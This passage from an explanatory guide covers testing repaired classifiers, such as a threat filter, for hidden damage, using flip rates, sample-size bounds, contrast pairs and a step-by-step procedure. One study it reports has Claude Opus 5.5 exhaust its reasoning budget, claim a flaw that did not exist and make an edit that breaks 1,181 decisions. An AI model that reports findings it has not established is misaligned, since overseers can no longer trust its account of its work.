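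Developers can find the cases at risk by running the repair once, testing the result on a large pool of cases that the old model handled correctly, adding the ones that broke to the retained set, and repeating until none break. For a single quadratic program, this gives the same answer as using the whole pool, because adding the remaining conditions wouldn't change a solution that already satisfies them. For a deep network the result is only approximate, and the final test needs cases that the repair never used.

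Look-alikes are also the cases that people most easily mislabel. If someone marks a real threat as harmless and retains it, a hard constraint prevents the repair from catching that threat and makes it less likely to catch similar ones. Several people should therefore check the labels of retained look-alikes, and where they disagree, a penalty may be safer than a hard constraint.

There is little direct evidence in model repair research for choosing retained cases this way. Hsu and colleagues varied how many reviews they retained but not which ones. Tokui and colleagues replaced Arachne's random sample with the correctly classified images that had the largest errors, reasoning that these lie near a class boundary, but they didn't report the effect of that change separately. The best support comes from refusal training, where 248 harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones prevented far more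 false refusals than about 22,000 general instructions did.

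## Which tests tell a real repair from a degenerate one?

A retained set protects only the cases in it and others like them, so developers also need tests on inputs that the repair never used. New failures of the same kind aren't enough. When Henn and colleagues fine-tuned their tissue classifier on one failure type together with images it already classified correctly, it got 88% to 99% of new failures of that type right. But it misclassified about 9% of the images it used to get right, and overall accuracy fell from 91% to 86%.

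The table shows which degenerate fixes each test catches in a filter repaired on missed threats.

| Test | Catches a constant fix? | Catches an inverted fix? | Catches a shared-feature shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threats of the kind the old filter missed | No | No | No |
| Share of each answer on ordinary messages | Yes | Not if the old answers were evenly split | Not if the feature is rare |
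| New harmless messages that the old filter passed | Yes | Yes | Only if they have the feature |
| Count of broken cases on ordinary messages | Yes | Yes | Not if the feature is rare |
| Held-out subgroup: harmless messages with the feature that the old filter passed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contrast pairs | Yes | Yes, if the old filter got one of the two right | Yes, if both messages have the feature |
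| Blanked input | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if the test isolates the feature |
| Shuffled inputs within a one-label set | No | No | No |

### Comparing answers without labels

The easiest useful test is to run the old and repaired filters on ordinary messages and compare how often each one flags them. This requires no labels, so developers can use live traffic.

In the thousand-message example, the old filter flags 104 messages. A perfect repair of its 16 misses would raise that to 120, while a shift of 1.6 raises it to about 410. A repair that only fixes misses can't increase the share of flagged messages by more than the share of all messages that the old filter missed, which is 1.6% here, so any larger increase must include new false alarms.

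A repair can reverse every answer without changing the share of each label. If the old model calls half of all reviews positive and half negative, reversing every answer leaves both shares at 50%. Developers should therefore also compare the two models' answers message by message. In a two-class task, every changed answer either fixes an error or makes a correct answer wrong. If more answers change than the old model had errors, some correct answers must have become wrong. The shift of 1.6 changes about 305 answers and the old filter made only 36 errors, so at least about 269 correct answers must have become wrong.

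Neither comparison reliably finds a shortcut based on a rare feature, because few answers change.

Another common check is to shuffle the inputs among the labels and see whether accuracy falls, as it should if the model uses its input. This check is informative only if the set contains both labels. In a set of missed threats, every label is "harmful", so shuffling leaves each threat with the same label, and accuracy can't change whether the repair is real or the model now labels every input "harmful".

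### Counting broken cases

Counting the cases a repair breaks requires labels and the answers of both the original and repaired models. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues sort the results into four groups in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*.

| | Wrong after the repair | Right after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the repair | Not repaired | Repaired |
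| Right before the repair | Broken | Not broken |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) shows that replacing a model can break many cases without changing its accuracy. The paper compares two networks of the same design, differing only in their random starting weights, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many.

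They call the broken share the negative flip rate:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{old answer}_i \text{ right and new answer}_i \text{ wrong}\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of test cases and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since $N$ includes cases the old model got wrong, the rate looks small for a weak old model. Dividing by the number of previously correct cases gives the break rate, which is the chance that an answer users could rely on has gone wrong.

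Yan and colleagues also divide the negative flip rate by the value it would have if the two models' errors were unrelated:

$$\text{NFR}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{(1-e_{\text{old}})\,e_{\text{new}}},$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the error rates. Two separately trained copies of a smaller network scored about 30% on this measure. In the thousand-message example, a filter that flags everything scores about 101%, so its errors have practically nothing to do with the old filter's.

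Developers need to report the number of broken cases beside the number of repaired cases, because an exact copy of the old model would break none without repairing any. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, reports losses beside gains for the same reason. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) separately counts losses of robustness, because an update can reduce a model's resistance to attack as well as its accuracy.

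Broken cases may be easiest to find among inputs on which the old model was unsure. Ishimoto and colleagues repaired three image classifiers with Arachne, the weight-search method that Sohn and colleagues tested on cats and dogs. They could predict which correct answers would break by using the old model's outputs and the correct labels, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93. Yan and colleagues found a weaker pattern when they compared separately trained networks, where broken cases tended to be uncertain but uncertainty didn't clearly separate them from the rest. Searching near the decision boundary is therefore a good way to find broken cases quickly, but estimating how common they are requires a random sample.

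### How many cases to test

Suppose a repair breaks a share $p$ of the cases that the old model got right. The chance that $n$ random cases include no broken one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest break rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding none:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works well when $n$ is above about 30.

| Cases tested, with none broken | Highest compatible break rate |
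|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a repair breaks none of 300 test cases, its overall break rate is limited to about 1%. But a subgroup that makes up 2% of traffic supplies only about six of those cases, and six cases without a break limit the subgroup's break rate only to 39%. If that subgroup is a dialect, a repair could wrongly block a third of its messages and still pass.

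A random sample would need about 15,000 messages to include 300 from that subgroup. Searching for messages from the subgroup and testing 300 of them takes much less work. Worst-group accuracy, which Liu and colleagues used to check results for blond men in CelebA, also depends on deliberately selecting and counting examples from a subgroup.

Checking many subgroups raises the chance of a false pass. If 20 subgroups all have break rates exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing with no broken cases, and there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Testing about 600 cases from each subgroup instead of 300 lowers that chance to 5%.

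Developers can allow a broken case if they run more tests. One break in 473 tests supports the same 1% limit as no breaks in 300. Developers should choose the number of tests and the number of permitted breaks beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks acceptable invalidates the calculation.

The formula also fails when it is applied to cases used in the repair. After Hsu and colleagues' repair, DistilBERT still classified all 800 retained reviews correctly, so the formula would put the break rate below 0.4%, but the rate on other reviews was 8.6%.

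Developers need far fewer tests to detect a large degenerate shift than a small one. The shift of 1.6 breaks about a third of the harmless messages that the old filter passed, so testing ten such messages would reveal it about 98% of the time. The shift of 0.5 breaks about 4.5% of them, so developers would need to test about 65 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one break.

### Contrast pairs

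A random sample of harmless messages may contain nothing that resembles the missed threats. Contrast pairs can supply harmless messages that do. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to examples from ten language datasets, usually to change the correct answer. In one film review, they turned a failed effort into a successful one and kept most of the other words.

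They scored each model on the edited examples and measured its consistency, the share of groups in which it got the original and every edited version right. The table shows three of the ten datasets.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Judging whether a sentence fits two pictures (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
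| Attaching a phrase to the right word (parsing) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The edits didn't make the film reviews much harder for people, who scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

The parsing model comes closest to giving a constant answer. It had to decide, for example, whether "with forks" belongs to "ate" or "spaghetti" in "We ate spaghetti with forks", and then do the same for "with meatballs". If its successes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs. It got both right in only 17.3%, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that it almost always kept its first choice whatever the phrase contained.

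A filter that flags everything is the extreme case of a degenerate repair. In a pair made of one threat and one harmless message, it always gets exactly one right. Its accuracy on individual messages is therefore 50%, but its consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both messages right, is zero. Developers should therefore score whole pairs.

To test a repair with pairs of messages, developers can take missed threats that they held back from training and edit each one until it is harmless. For example, "I'll be outside your house tonight with a knife" could become "I'll be outside your house tonight with a pizza". The edit has to keep whatever the failures share, such as slang, a signature line or an unusual format. If it removes a slang word, a filter that simply flags every message with that word will get both messages right.

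If the old filter passed the threat and wrongly flagged the harmless version, a fix that simply reverses its answers will get both right. Developers should report such pairs separately and rely on pairs in which the old filter passed the harmless message. Gardner and colleagues advise writing examples without looking at a model's answers, because looking can bias the examples towards that model's quirks. It is therefore better to write all the pairs first and sort them by the old filter's answers afterwards.

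For most of Gardner and colleagues' datasets, an expert took one to three minutes to make an edit, so 100 pairs would take up to five hours. But they point out that such tests can expose a failure and can't rule one out. A model can pass every pair and still fail on a similar message that the test doesn't include.

### What a blanked input can prove

Another way to test for a constant fix is to give the repaired filter an empty message. A filter that ignores its input gives an empty message the same output as a threat. If the repaired filter flags threats but not the empty message, its output must depend on the input in some way, though perhaps only on one slang word.

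Flagging an empty message is weaker evidence of a degenerate repair, because the filter may never have seen one in training and its answer may not reflect its behaviour on real messages. Comparing the logit with the old filter's is more informative. If it has risen by 1.6 on the empty message and by about 1.6 on most ordinary messages, the repair has probably shifted the logit regardless of the input. An empty message may not reveal an inverted fix. In the simple classifier with logit $w \cdot x$, an empty message has $x = 0$, so its logit is 0 whatever the weights are.

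Researchers more often use blanking to test a dataset. They remove part of every input, train a new model, called a partial-input baseline, on what is left, and measure its accuracy. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that a model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right, compared with 88.3% for a model that saw both sentences, so many of the labels can be predicted without the premise.

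Developers can train a small classifier on the messages' source, length or language alone. If it predicts the labels well, a model could learn a shortcut from the training data. This test is more useful on the repair set and retained set combined. On a one-label repair set alone, the result is trivial, because a new model can get every example right from a blank input.

That doesn't prove that the repaired model takes the shortcut. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the context of examples that a partial-input model had labelled correctly, so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input still used the context, even when the rest of the input strongly suggested another answer.

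A low score doesn't prove that the data are clean either. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which the premise was the name of the correct label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, while a model that sees both parts can get everything right by copying the premise. They also designed a version with one code word in each sentence. Neither word alone predicts the label, but the two together always do, so blanking either sentence hides the pattern.

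The original data also contained a milder case. Giving the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, solving about 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the word "camera" changed its answer to the correct one, "contradiction". Similar training examples described children smiling at a camera. A repaired filter could likewise react to a slang word only in short messages, and tests of the word alone and of length alone might both miss that.

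A more direct test changes the suspected cue and keeps the meaning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this with agents' records. It moves one cue and leaves the error in place, so only the cue can explain any change in the answer. For the filter, developers could replace the slang word with an ordinary synonym. If threats then pass, or harmless messages stop being flagged, the filter was relying on the word.

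### Two studies that counted damage almost completely

Most tests can only sample the possible inputs. Two studies from late 2026 used tasks small enough to be tested on every input or on several hundred thousand of them.

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied small networks that developers can convert into readable Python code. One task was to sort lists of one to six values drawn from five symbols. There are only 19,530 such lists, so they tested every one.

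Networks trained with the ordinary recipe averaged 11 failures. One known failure was a list of six 3s, which an early network returned with a 1 in front. Lee and colleagues therefore retrained the networks with many more lists dominated by one value. In all five training runs, the new networks correctly sorted all five lists of six identical values, but total failures rose.

| Training recipe | Failures in each of the five runs | Average |
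|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 45% targeted examples | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| 30% targeted examples, with more varied ordinary examples kept | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |

In the first run, the retrained network missorted at least 63 lists that the ordinary network sorted correctly. A sampled test could easily miss this, because at 47.8 failures per 19,530 lists, a random sample of 300 has about a 48% chance of containing no failures.

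The analysis suggested that repeated difficult examples had displaced other examples from the training data. Removing duplicates and keeping the ordinary examples produced one network with no failures, but only after about 30 exploratory training runs, and the average was still higher than before. The experiment involved retraining whole networks and showed no evidence of a constant or inverted answer, but it supports counting damage beyond the target, whatever the cause.

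The same kind of repair worked on another task, counting how often each value occurs in a list. One network failed on 42 of 335,922 possible lists, all with a value that appeared six or seven times. After retraining with more such lists, all five networks got every list right. The original failures occurred partly because the training data had no example with the answer seven, so the early program that Lee and colleagues inspected could count to seven but had no label for it.

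Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, compared repair methods on failures that all had the same correct answer. Their networks screened requests for radiotherapy plans. A request had to go to a physicist ("escalate") if it broke any of four rules, and otherwise went to automated planning. They planted flaws through the training data, for instance by making every request that broke one rule also break another, so the network could ignore the first rule and still fit the data. In all 18 flawed networks, the planted failures were requests that should have been escalated.

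The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights and the written rules and asked it to find and repair any flaw by editing the weights. It had no data and couldn't run code. They also tried a script that was given the broken rule and added a strong vote to escalate, and two kinds of fine-tuning on a set of 200,000 requests that included both labels. They ran each repaired network on about 420,000 requests and counted the broken cases.

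| Repair method | Networks repaired | Broken cases per network or run |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 18 | None in 14 repaired networks, 2 and 18 in the other two |
| Script that knew the broken rule | 18 of 18 | None in 12 networks, up to 5,074 in the other six |
| Fine-tuning at a constant learning rate | 18 of 18 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |
| Fine-tuning on the original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 0 to 114, median 3 |

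All four methods fixed the planted failures in the networks they repaired, so a test on those failures alone would hardly have distinguished them.

The successful edits changed a median of three of the 433 parameters, while fine-tuning changed nearly all of them. But small edits weren't always safe. In one of the two networks it failed to repair, Claude ran out of its reasoning budget and then claimed a flaw that didn't exist. Its edit changed one parameter and broke 1,181 decisions, all missed escalations and nearly all under the same rule. In a healthy network, a two-parameter edit made in the same circumstances broke 2,018 decisions.

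Nusrat and Nusrat also ran the edited networks in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise number format that developers often use for speed. Every edit that had written weights of 100,000 or more failed. In most of these networks, the score became too large to represent and then undefined, so networks that had worked at full precision now sent every request to automated planning. Accuracy fell to 24.8%, the share of requests that belonged there.

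The study also shows why subgroups need their own tests. One planted flaw affected only requests with a missing structure and a tumour target volume in a narrow range. About one in 400 random requests met both conditions, so Nusrat and Nusrat generated 17,281 requests inside that range.

These networks are tiny, and exact rules gave the correct answer for every request. A message filter has no such rules, so its developers have to pay people to label test cases and can check only a small part of the messages it will receive.

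### A test procedure for a one-label repair

The steps below start with the tests that take the least work, and use the example of a filter repaired on threats it had missed. The 1% limit on the break rate and the 90% targets are also examples, and developers should set their own before testing. If the filter fails a step and the developers change the repair, they need new cases for every step that used labels.

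1. Set aside the test cases before training. Fail if any test case, or a near copy of one, is in the repair set or the retained set.
2. Run the repaired filter on 100 new threats of the kind the old filter missed. Pass if it catches at least 90. If it fails, the repair was too weak or the filter memorised its examples.
3. Compare both filters on 10,000 unlabelled ordinary messages. Fail if the share of flagged messages rises by clearly more than the old miss rate, or if clearly more answers change than the old filter had errors. In the thousand-message example, these limits are 1.6 percentage points and 3.6% of messages.
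4. Test 300 random harmless messages that the old filter passed. Pass if the repaired filter flags none of them.
5. Test 300 threats that the old filter caught. Pass if the repaired filter still catches all of them. This finds inversions and damage that harmless messages can't reveal.
6. List the features that most of the repair set shares, such as a word, source, language or format. For each one, find 300 harmless messages that have the feature and that the old filter passed. Pass if the repaired filter flags none of them. With about 20 features, use 600 messages for each.
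7. Test 100 contrast pairs in which the old filter missed the threat and passed the harmless message. Then lower the old filter's threshold until it catches as many of these threats as the repaired filter does. Pass if the repaired filter gets both messages right in at least 90 pairs and clearly beats the old filter with its lower threshold. Like the ranking test, this comparison exposes a repair that has only shifted the output.
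8. Replace each suspected cue with a neutral equivalent in the contrast pairs, and run an empty message through both filters. Fail if replacing a cue changes the answer in more than 5% of messages. If only the repaired filter flags the empty message, check the logits for a shift before going on.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 7 with the filter exactly as users will meet it, including its number format, threshold and surrounding instructions. Fail if any of those steps no longer passes.
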